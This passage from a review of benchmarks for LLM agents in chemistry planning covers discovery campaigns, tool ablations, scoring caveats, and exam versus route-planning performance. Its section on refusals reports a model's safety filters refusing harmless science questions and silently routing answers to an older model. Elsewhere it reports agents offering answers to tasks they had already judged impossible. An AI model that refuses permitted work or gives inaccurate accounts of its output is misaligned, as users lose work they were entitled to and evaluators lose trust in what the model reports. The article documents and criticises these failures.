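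The planners also differed in the variety of their discoveries, which a simple count doesn't show. On the metallic systems, the agent's discoveries covered about 11 compositions, compared with 19 for the filtered pipeline, but included a wider range of crystal symmetries. In longer runs by Feng and colleagues, with 300 tests each, the pipeline averaged 134 discoveries, compared with 86 for agents using GPT-5.6 Luna and 64 for those using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents' discoveries covered only about 20 compositions, so the agents seem to have kept returning to familiar ones. Neither study tested the largest models of late 2026.

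### Working out how a reaction behaves

Some campaigns aim to explain a reaction instead of finding its best conditions. The chemistry part of *LLM-AutoSciLab*, by Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The planner can change seven quantities, including concentrations, temperature and acidity, and must recover the formula for the reaction rate without being told which of the seven matter.

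Their system asks language models for several possible formulas, then picks an experiment on which the formulas disagree. Two standard candidates are

simple saturation: *v* = *VS*/(*K* + *S*)

inhibition by excess substrate: *v* = *VS*/(*K* + *S* + *S*²/*Kᵢ*)

where *v* is the rate, *S* is the concentration of the starting substance (the substrate), and *V*, *K* and *Kᵢ* are constants. With *V* = 1, *K* = 1 and *Kᵢ* = 10, both formulas give a rate of 0.091 at *S* = 0.1, so an experiment there would be wasted. At *S* = 20, they give 0.95 and 0.33, and one measurement can settle the question.

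With GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, the system recovered the correct formula in 35.1% of tasks. Bayesian experimental design, which picks the experiments expected to reduce uncertainty the most, recovered it in 31.6%. Ordinary Bayesian optimization recovered it in 5.3%, which is unsurprising because that method is designed to find a maximum. The language model alone did not recover the formula in any task.

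LLM-AutoSciLab's lead over Bayesian experimental design is doubtful. The published percentages imply that the other methods attempted only 38 tasks, three of them hard, while LLM-AutoSciLab attempted all 57, including 21 hard ones. On the easy and medium tasks, Bayesian experimental design appears to have solved 12 of 35 and LLM-AutoSciLab 11 of 36. Any lead therefore depends on the hard tasks, where LLM-AutoSciLab solved nine of 21 and Bayesian experimental design solved none of the three it attempted, which are too few for a meaningful comparison.

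### Do models learn from the results?

A model could do well in a campaign just by knowing chemistry, without learning from the experiments. In 2025, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* reported that several language-model agents performed about the same whatever feedback they received. Newer models seem to use feedback. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which tested models on gene-editing experiments, hiding the earlier results lowered every language model's performance.

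Choosing informative experiments is a separate skill. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a fixed budget for experiments to find which variables directly affect an outcome in a simulated system with meaningless variable names. The researchers traced 94.5% of the errors to inadequate experiments and the rest to misreading good evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all the direct causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received data from well-controlled experiments, but it rarely ran such experiments itself. It often changed one variable while letting the others vary, like a chemist who changes the ligand without keeping the temperature constant.

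Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 17% to 78% when its budget was 125 times larger, mostly because the model tested more variables, not because it tested them properly. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being prompted to and was right in all 15 of its cases. The test contains no chemistry, so it can't measure how much subject knowledge would help, but the results suggest that the strongest models are still better than the rest at designing experiments.

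### Recorded, simulated and live feedback

Replaying recorded results is cheap and gives every agent the same conditions. But the original researchers had already chosen the 384 sets of Suzuki conditions, and making that choice is a large part of planning a campaign. The results are also public, so a model may have memorized some of them. Wen and Liu let agents search the web but blocked known sources of the answers.

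Their ban on repeats also removes a decision that real experiments require. Measurements are noisy, so a high yield may be luck, and the experimenter must decide whether to measure it again. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested this decision with simulated protein experiments and a budget of 60 measurements. On their main test, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75–94% of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose a winner it had measured only once. All five ended with a worse candidate than a simple rule that tried small changes to its current best and used 24% of its measurements for repeats.

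The models that repeated experiments too often had mostly run out of new ones to propose, and giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition. Autonomous Science Bench always provides such a list, so it may make campaigns look easier than they would be in a laboratory where the model has to propose the options itself.

Simulated feedback allows an agent to propose experiments that nobody has done, as in MADE and the search for metal complexes in SDE. But a search for the highest predicted value tends to favor candidates whose values the simulation overestimates. Wen and Liu reduced this risk in their propylene campaign by limiting it to copper alloys similar to those used to train its oracle. In MADE, the oracle, the energy filter and Chemeleon were all trained on overlapping data, so they may make the same errors. LLM-AutoSciLab's simulated reactions have no noise.

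Feng and colleagues propose using a simulation that needs little computation for most of the search and a more accurate one for occasional checks, which also correct the first simulation as the search proceeds. On MADE, language-model agents that ran the accurate simulation after every proposal needed at least six times as many of its calculations to make the same number of discoveries as agents that used it only for occasional checks. The accurate simulation in this test was still a machine-learned model, not a laboratory experiment.

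Live experiments avoid these problems but bring others, such as delays, breakdowns and lost samples. Qin and colleagues ran their robot for a total of 24 hours without human help, but its task, mixing food colouring, is very forgiving by laboratory standards. Autonomous Science Bench has a planned live version, in which a physical laboratory would make the measurements that agents request. So far, Wen and Liu have defined only how agents would communicate with the laboratory.

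A live laboratory could not run a full budget of experiments for every agent. In the Suzuki campaign, ten agents with batches of 48 would need 480 reactions per round. If the laboratory could run only 150, Wen and Liu's proposed scheduler could give full batches to up to three agents that seemed likely enough to succeed, based on their replay results and progress so far. It would use the remaining capacity for the experiments that would best help it decide which agent to recommend. The scheduler would have to estimate how the other agents would have done with full budgets, using a model trained on replayed campaigns. If replay results predict live performance poorly, the scheduler could give a good agent too few experiments to show how well it can perform.

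## How much do tools and test conditions change the score?

An agent's score in a campaign, or in any other test that involves software, depends on the tools, the scaffold and the test rules as well as the model. Researchers measure the effect of these other factors by changing them while keeping the model the same. In chemistry, such changes have more than doubled some scores and lowered others.

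### The same model with and without 29 tools

In 2024, Yu and colleagues gave 29 tools to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two of the leading models. The tools included a Python interpreter, a search of the chemical database PubChem, and neural networks that predict reactions. The researchers compared each model's results with and without the tools on 14 kinds of specialised task and three sets of exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialised tasks and on all the exams.

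| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Propose reactants for a product | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Turn SMILES into a chemical name | 0.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
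| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

With tools, both models did far better on most of these specialised tasks, and their scores were almost identical. This suggests that the tools largely determined the result. A model that passes a molecule to a reaction-prediction program and copies the answer will do about as well as the program, however much chemistry the model knows.

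On the exams, the tools lowered four of the six scores by 6 to 10 points. Only Claude's score on calculation questions clearly improved, and running Python probably helped there. The exam sets are small, so a 6.7-point drop on the 93 graduate-level questions is about six questions. But ChemCrow, the older agent, scored below its underlying model in all six comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

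A chemistry expert examined the GPT-4o agent's errors on the specialised tasks and on the school and college exam questions. Tools caused over 99% of the 102 errors on the specialised tasks, usually because a neural network made a wrong prediction. On the exam questions, over 90% of the agent's 64 errors were in its reasoning. It generally chose a sound method but then made a mistake such as misremembering a fact, overlooking something in the question, or picking the wrong option after a correct analysis.

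Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem, and that some outputs conflict with what it learned in training. They did not test either explanation.

### What newer models gain from tools

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 newer models and 1,078 chemistry tasks, from planning syntheses to identifying compounds from spectra. Every model did much better when it could call 75 specialised tools built on software that chemists use. GLM-5.3, the overall leader, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 without, while Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, in last place, scored 0.302 and 0.148.

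The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of tools because some tasks are impossible without them. For example, 50 optimization tasks give credit only for conditions the model has tested, and 20 simulation tasks require output files. But these 70 tasks account for less than 0.03 of GLM-5.3's gain. The test also included no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models, which is a larger limitation.

Planning remained difficult even with tools. The best model's ten proposals included the recorded patent route for only 31% of targets, although exact matching rejected some valid routes. Ling-3.0-Flash ranked twelfth overall but first on the optimization tasks. In the Suzuki couplings, the three highest-ranked models started with the ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which had the best average yield in most of the tasks. They may have passed over this cheap and effective option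 because of their chemical knowledge.

*ReTRACE* used USPTO-190 to test an agent that plans routes with Claude Opus 4.8, removing one group of tools at a time. A program checked the structures in each route, and a language model then looked for steps that could not work. These verdicts matched a chemist's on 57 of 59 routes, but the chemist's review covered only six targets and was not blind.

| Tools available to Claude Opus 4.8 | First route passes | At least one of ten passes |
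|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| No models that propose reactions | 42.3% | 77.8% |
| No scoring of whole routes | 52.1% | 86.8% |
| No tools for analysing molecules | 60.5% | 84.2% |

Without route scoring, the agent found a good route almost as often but was less likely to rank it first. Removing the models that propose reactions did the most harm, lowering the first-route score by 28 points. Replacing Opus 4.8 with GPT-6.2 Astra while keeping all the tools raised the score by 28 points, to 97.9%, so on this test a better model helped as much as the most useful group of tools. Each reduced version ran only once, and the drop without the molecule-analysis tools could be due to chance.

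### Longer workflows

Tools are less useful if a model can't carry out a long sequence of calls correctly. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 1,780 tools and 259 tasks from physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. One task asks which of four hydrocarbons has the best shape for a binding site. The model has to convert their names into structures, calculate their three-dimensional shapes and combine two measurements into a score. Most tasks contain several sub-questions, and the model passes only if it answers all of them correctly.

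The tasks come in three lengths: up to three steps, four to seven, and eight or more. The table gives the percentage of tasks that models from 2024 and 2025 passed. The last three columns are for runs with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Up to 3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 |
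| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 32.6 | 54.2 | 33.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 28.9 | 28.8 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 18.7 | 36.0 | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Average of all models | 23.3 | 28.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 |

Tools raised the average score by only five points, although the choice of tasks favoured tool use. Shen and colleagues dropped questions that leading models could usually answer and kept only those that an agent could solve with the toolkit.

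Success fell by about two-thirds between the shortest and longest tasks. If GPT-5's errors at each step were independent, its 58.8% on short tasks would imply at most 24% on long ones (0.588^(8/3) ≈ 0.24). It scored 34.6%, perhaps because it corrected some of its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than the same calculation predicts. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways, and the published breakdown by length doesn't include runs without tools.

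In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), all the models tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also did worse as chemistry tasks required more rounds of tool calls.

### The framework and the fit of the tools

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* introduced Corral, a set of test environments for agents in chemistry and materials science, and compared two common frameworks for connecting a model to its tools. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model sends each request in a fixed format.

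The choice of framework made little difference. Success depended much more on how well the tools suited the task, which the researchers estimated by comparing the meanings of the tool and task descriptions. Neither framework could make up for unsuitable tools. If the model already had the knowledge the task required, a framework could add work without improving the result.

For the full Corral study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight domains. They then fitted a statistical model to see what predicted success. The language models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained. The environment and the scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the framework for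 only 1.5%.

That 1.5% does not include the effect of the tools, because both frameworks used the same ones in each environment, and it comes from just two fairly similar frameworks. Larger changes to a scaffold can affect the score a great deal. In *ReTRACE*, GPT-5.6 Sol's first route passed for 65.8% of targets inside the full system and for 32.1% when it wrote routes directly in Codex, though the two set-ups had different budgets.

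In Corral's retrosynthesis tasks, agents that received the first one or two steps of an earlier successful attempt did no better than usual. They improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

In *MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), models have to write their own code using pymatgen, a Python library for analysing materials, instead of calling a ready-made function. The benchmark has 49 problems with 138 calculations, such as finding the energy of a crystal defect in gallium nitride. GPT-4o's programs ran without errors 46% of the time, and only 18% of its calculations were correct.

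Going by the percentages Liu and colleagues report, looking things up in pymatgen's official documentation raised the share of correct calculations to about 24%. Documentation written by another language model, with more examples, raised it to 40%. When GPT-4o could also run its code and revise it, the share reached about 55%. A more elaborate system, which broke each problem into parts and re-ranked its search results, reached only about 35%.

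Running the code mostly fixed errors that stopped programs from working. Failures from missing imports fell from 16 to 5, and calls to nonexistent functions fell from 7 to 1. Failures from faulty logic rose from 5 to 12, probably because more programs ran far enough to give a wrong answer. An error message can reveal a misspelled function, but a program that calculates the wrong quantity may not produce one.

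### Tools as an external check

Corin Wagen, in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, argues that scientific agents will always need tools, partly because a model can't reliably check its own reasoning. Language models mostly work with text, and it is hard to tell from a SMILES string whether a molecule will fit into a protein's pocket. A model may confidently predict that it fits, but a docking program, which places the molecule's three-dimensional structure in the pocket, can show that it is too large.

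Wagen also argues that established tools contain expertise that a model would otherwise have to work out each time. He adds that they are much cheaper than a large model for routine calculations, and that the record of tool calls helps a chemist see how the agent reached a decision. He develops simulation tools for a living and acknowledges the bias.

The argument is strongest for errors the tool can measure directly. Wagen himself notes that docking is good at ruling out molecules that are too big but poor at predicting how tightly a molecule binds. Catalogue look-ups in route planning are similarly limited.

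### How tools introduce new errors

An external check also helps only if the model runs it correctly and acts on the result. In SciAgentGym, weaker models often repeated similar tool calls without getting new information. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and passed 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and passed 41.3%. After an error message, the typical model changed its behaviour only about a third of the time.

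Even a correct calculation can lead to a wrong answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) asked agents 158 questions that require PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. In one case, the program's report gave a pH of 2.751, and a separate file the agent had requested gave more digits, 2.75065. The agent read only that file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and answered 2.750.

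To isolate the problem, the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue from simulations it had already run, with the report either in the conversation or in a file it had to open. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the file. Because the simulations were the same, the gap came from the scaffold, not the chemistry. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models showed no clear overall loss with the file. Telling an agent to answer from the report solved the problem, but telling it to round correctly did not.

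Models can also rely too heavily on tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of a code interpreter that 14 models used for arithmetic. On problems they could solve without the tool, the models accepted the false result a third of the time on average. In a similar test with web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33–40% of their correct answers. Telling the models to verify the results reduced the problem.

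*When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that agents accepted a neural network's predictions almost without question, and that stronger models questioned them even less. Neither study involved chemistry, but many chemistry tools are also neural networks whose predictions are sometimes wrong.

The agents in *Crucible* often made the opposite mistake of ignoring correct tool results. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was identifying an unknown compound, a tool showed that its leading candidate had the wrong molecular formula, but the model still ranked that structure above one with the right formula. On seven design tasks that no molecule could satisfy, the agents proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that the task was impossible.

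So the evidence supports Wagen's case for tools, but not the idea that a model will always use a checking tool well. A scaffold can avoid some of these failures by rejecting any answer that fails a required check, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

Differences in reasoning effort are easy to miss when a table lists only the model's name. More effort doesn't always help. In *ReTRACE*, GPT-5.6 Sol's first route passed for 64.2% of targets on the fast setting, 65.8% on the standard one and 63.7% on the most thorough. These settings also changed the search budget, so the result doesn't isolate reasoning effort. In SDE, the effects of reasoning effort also vary between tasks. A low output limit can matter more, as it probably did for GLM-5.2 in the Solvent comparison.

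The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, then over *k* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance that every attempt succeeds = *pᵏ*

With *p* = 0.5 and five attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 97%, and the chance that all five succeed is 3%. The higher number is relevant if a chemist can easily recognize a good plan among several, and the lower one if a laboratory has to rely on the agent every time. On Corral's hardest chemistry tasks, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

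Web access changes what a test measures. An agent that can search might find a published synthesis of its target, so a good score may show skill at searching instead of planning. Liu and colleagues ran the *Crucible* agents' code offline for this reason. In MatScope, however, searching the literature barely improved the models' scores.

### Refusals and silent switches

Safeguards can change which model answers a question. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters to screen prompts for potentially harmful requests. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, the filters covered chemistry as well as biology and cybersecurity.

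*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside testers used Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts to Fable 5 went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The coding agent Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Testers who used the API received a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

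Artificial Analysis recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions, but the score was published under Fable 5's name.

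Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports that the next version still frequently refused tasks related to biology and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5, released in the meantime, addressed many complaints about refusals of harmless science questions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

None of these testers ran a chemistry planning benchmark, so the refusal rate on such tasks is unknown. But even a modest rate would make scores hard to compare. Suppose a model refuses 10% of targets and succeeds on 60% of the rest, and the fallback succeeds on half of the refused ones. The score is 59% with the fallback, 54% if refusals count as failures, and 60% if the tester leaves refusals out. Leaving them out also changes the test, because the filters may flag particular kinds of molecule, such as those that resemble toxins.

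Long plans are more likely to include work by the weaker model because an agent sends many requests. If each of 20 requests had an independent 2% chance of triggering a switch, about a third of plans would be affected (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, runs sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through.

Anthropic also required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on those terms. Chemists with unpublished target molecules would face the same choice. Kamber could use such molecules with Anthropic's Mythos models, but a score for Mythos may not match what users would get from the filtered Fable version.

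### What a score has to state

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the provider, reasoning effort, temperature (which controls randomness), output limit and fallback model behind its scores. A score for scientific planning needs more detail. To be comparable with another score, it should state:

- the exact model version, the date, and whether the tester used an app or the programming interface
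- the reasoning effort, temperature, and limits on output, time and tool calls
- the scaffold, with the version of every tool and database, including the building-block stock, and the form in which the model receives tool results
- the number of attempts per task, how the tester chose among the answers, and how much the results varied between runs
- whether the agent could search the web, and which sources the tester blocked
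- how many requests the model refused or passed to another model, which model that was, and the score with refusals counted as failures
- the tasks used and the scoring rule, including the name of any model that acted as judge and how often it agreed with experts
- the scores of the same model without tools and of the same tools without a language model
- the cost of each success, which differed tenfold between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra in Autonomous Science Bench

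## Do good answers to science questions predict good plans?

Exams are quicker and cheaper to run than planning tests, and developers publish exam scores for most new models. If those scores predicted planning ability, a chemist could choose a model without further testing. The best evidence comes from SDE, which tested the same models on questions and on research projects. It found that performance on the two was only loosely related, but the questions and projects differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why.

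### Where exam scores stand

GPQA is a set of science questions written by experts with doctorates, and testers normally run it without tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023, compared with 70% for human experts. GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, and Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond in mid-2026, with some answers coming from Opus 4.8. The Diamond set has only 198 questions, so a one-point lead amounts to about two questions, and the test can no longer separate the strongest models.

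Many models also outscored the chemistry PhD students who took part in the study on ChemBench, a large set of chemistry questions from 2025.

Song and colleagues argue that such exams, including the broader Humanity's Last Exam, mostly test isolated knowledge. They compare a high score to straight A's in coursework, which do not make someone a great researcher.

### Questions drawn from research projects

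To build SDE, experts divided research projects that interested them into 43 scenarios, such as predicting a reaction's product or working out a structure from spectra. They then wrote questions for each scenario or adapted them from databases. SDE has 276 questions in chemistry, 486 in materials science, 200 in biology and 163 in physics.

The best scores from the 2025 models were 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.75 in materials (GPT-5), 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1) and 0.60 in physics (GPT-5). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the demands of real research, but the format of the questions probably contributes too. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, where it chose from a few options, and 0.23 on working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, where it had to write the answer in SMILES. One NMR question gives the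 formula C₁₃H₁₂OSe and a list of signals, and the model has to deduce that a selenium atom joins two benzene rings, one with a methoxy group. Guessing would score about 25% on a question with four options but much less on one where the model has to write out the structure.

The chemistry average is also less precise than you would expect from 276 questions, because it gives equal weight to twelve scenarios and the one on infrared spectra has only five questions. A single answer there changes the average by 1.7 points.

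Reasoning clearly improved scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.600 over all the scenarios, compared with 0.506 for DeepSeek-V3.1, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. For example, Lipinski's rule of five checks four properties of a molecule against set limits to estimate whether the body can absorb a drug taken by mouth. Reasoning raised accuracy on this task from 0.65 to 1.00.

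More reasoning effort helped less. Moving GPT-5 from medium to high effort changed its scores in biology, materials and physics by no more than 0.02. Its chemistry score rose from 0.53 to 0.60, but four more correct answers on infrared spectra would produce that gain.

### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry, the correlation between any two of these models was above 0.8.

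The models often failed on the same questions too. One scenario has 22 questions on making metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metals and organic linkers. All four models answered the same 16 questions correctly and missed the same four. Their average accuracy was about 78%, so if their errors were independent, all four would miss a given question about 0.2% of the time (0.22⁴), or about 0.05 questions in 22.

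Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data explain the overlap. It could also arise because some questions are harder than others or because the answer key contains errors, although an expert panel reviewed every question. If shared training is the cause, a laboratory that uses one company's model to check a plan from another company's model may miss the errors that matter most. A majority vote among several models would have the same weakness.

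Song and colleagues also collected the two questions in each scenario that the leading models most often got wrong. Every model scored below 0.12 on these 86 questions except GPT-5-pro, which scored 0.224 and costs twelve times as much as GPT-5. The comparison favours GPT-5-pro because the researchers chose the questions based on the other models' wrong answers.

### Good answers about reactions, poor routes

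In SDE's projects, a model proposes something, a program evaluates it, and the model uses the result to improve its next proposal. The route-planning project used 100 targets from Pistachio Hard. A model received three known routes to similar molecules, wrote its own route, and could then revise it, with a limit of 100 queries per target. A route counted as solved if its starting materials could be bought and its reactions passed the program's checks.

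GPT-5 did well on the retrosynthesis questions but solved only 53 targets. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without explicit reasoning, solved the most.

| Model | Average on all SDE questions | Routes solved, of 100 | Steps per attempt | Valid steps | Steps that added invalid SMILES | Reaction missing from database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.658 | 53 | 3.7 | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.637 | 53 | 3.5 | 32% | 5% | 49% |
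| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.600 | 42 | 3.2 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.491 | 49 | 2.9 | 35% | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.489 | 60 | 2.7 | 37% | 16% | 54% |

The models' ranking on questions barely predicts their ranking on routes, but GPT-4o's lead is uncertain. Each model had only one run, and a difference of seven targets in 100 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's 18-target lead over DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to be real.

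Song and colleagues mainly blame invalid SMILES for the newer models' poor results. That explanation fits GPT-5, GPT-5-chat and DeepSeek-R1, which all wrote more invalid molecules than GPT-4o, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote by far the fewest and still solved seven fewer targets than GPT-4o.

Sonnet's most distinctive problem was updating the list of molecules it still needed to make or buy, which each model had to do after every step. For paracetamol, the list would start with paracetamol alone and then become 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. A model that left paracetamol on the list would make an error even if its chemistry was right. Sonnet got the list wrong in 19% of its steps and GPT-4o in 9%.

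GPT-4o also wrote shorter routes, which gave it fewer chances to fail. If each step's validity were independent, a route of average length would have only valid steps about 7% of the time for GPT-4o (0.37^2.7) and 1% of the time for GPT-5 (0.29^3.7). The final scores are much closer than these estimates because the models could keep their valid steps and try again.

The most common problem for every model was proposing a reaction that was not in the patent database. Some of these reactions may have been impossible, and others merely unrecorded. When a reaction was missing, the program looked for a similar one to use instead, so a solved route may contain reactions that the model did not propose.

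GPT-4o's results against older planners were also mixed. Six combinations of a conventional reaction model and a search algorithm solved between 26 and 83 of the same targets, and GPT-4o beat two of them and trailed four. Newer models have probably improved. On the 70-molecule sample of Pistachio Hard in the Solvent comparison, five frontier models from 2026 solved 39–59% with at most five turns each. The two tests used different checks, but the newer models came close to GPT-4o's result with far fewer chances to revise.

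### Why 0.85 on questions is compatible with 53 routes

Routes in Pistachio Hard average 7.5 reactions, and every reaction in a route has to be right. A model that got 85% of individual reactions right would therefore complete only about 30% of routes of that length (0.85^7.5 ≈ 0.30). By that calculation, 53% after many revisions is not surprisingly low.

The questions were probably easier than the steps of a route as well. One of them gives a molecule with an amine group on a benzene ring and four possible last steps for making it, and the model has to pick the poor one. Two options uncover an amine that the chemist had masked earlier, and one converts a nitro group into an amine. The fourth forms a bond between nitrogen and a CH₂ group, which the molecule doesn't contain. A model can find the answer by noticing that the CH₂ group is missing, without considering where the starting materials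 would come from or what would happen in the next step.

In a route, the model has to propose the reaction itself, write every reactant correctly and carry the result into the next step. The questions also used different molecules from the route project, so a model may have done better on the questions partly because their molecules were simpler. SDE therefore shows that a high score on such questions is not enough for good route planning, but not that single-step knowledge is unimportant.

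### Poor answers about metal complexes, a fast search

Transition-metal complexes, which have ligands attached to a central metal atom, produced the opposite result. No model correctly answered more than a few of SDE's ten questions on their properties, and the breakdown in The Decoder implies that the four leading models together gave 10 correct answers out of 40.

In the matching project, a model had to find the palladium complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. A list of 50 ligands gave 1.37 million possible complexes. The model started with the calculated properties of 20 of them. In each of up to 20 rounds, it proposed ten more and received their properties.

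GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best complex within 100 proposals from all five starting sets. A search of 100 random picks would find it about once in 14,000 attempts. GPT-5-chat, a non-reasoning model, never found it, so reasoning mattered much more here than in route planning.

Song and colleagues conclude that a model can search well without detailed knowledge of how structure affects properties, and they attribute the success partly to serendipity. A simpler explanation is that the questions tested knowledge the search did not need. Many were about the metal's oxidation state (roughly, its charge) or its spin state (how its electrons pair up). Every complex in the project contained palladium in the same oxidation state, with the same square arrangement of ligands, which normally fixes the spin state too.

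Polarisability also follows a fairly simple trend, since larger molecules with more loosely held electrons are usually more polarisable. If each ligand contributes a roughly constant amount, the model only has to identify which of the 50 ligands contribute most, and each round's results help it do so. A simple program that adds up estimated ligand contributions would be a useful baseline for this test.

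Results were more mixed on a second version of the task, in which the models had to find complexes with different balances of polarisability and the energy gap between the highest filled electron orbital and the lowest empty one. DeepSeek-R1 found the widest range of good compromises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fastest model on the first version, stayed close to its starting examples in three of the five runs.

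### Agreement on subjects, but not on models

Results on questions and projects were sometimes consistent. Models that were good at questions about molecular properties generally did well at designing molecules. Reasoning models scored well on predicting the dimensions of crystals from X-ray patterns, and the new crystal structures they proposed were stable more often than those from many specialised generators.

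This agreement helps show which subjects models can handle, but it is less useful for choosing between models. In one molecule-design task, models tried to find compounds predicted to block JNK3, a protein involved in cell stress. The score ran from 0 to 1 and rewarded finding good candidates early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.865, GPT-4o 0.796 and GPT-5 0.695, although GPT-5 had the best average on the questions. GPT-5 often repeated molecules it had already proposed. It also ran with a higher randomness setting than the others, because its setting could not be lowered.

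The models' ranking changed again on another design task, based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin. GPT-5's ten best molecules averaged 0.765, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 0.456, the lowest of any method tested. JNK3 results would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for sitagliptin, even though the two tasks used the same procedure. Exam scores are unlikely to be a better guide.

### MedChemBench

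A newer test, MedChemBench, separates different skills within a single set of problems. OpenAI introduced it in November 2026 in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents on early drug research. Each problem recreates a point at which a team had a biological target, some compounds and some results, and had to interpret the results or decide what to do next.

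The models had no tools or feedback. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* that, at the highest reasoning effort all eleven models shared, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. The 24-point gap between the two Sol models shows that large gains were still possible, although in 2025 Song and colleagues had found little progress between successive OpenAI models and suggested that their improvement on discovery tasks was slowing.

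GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.4% on building molecular structures, but only 50.4% on ranking and choosing compounds and 47.0% on predicting numerical values. Its overall score was 84.5%, so the last two skills can account for at most 31% of the available credit, even if the model was perfect at everything else. The total therefore mainly measures how well a model handles structures and explains evidence.

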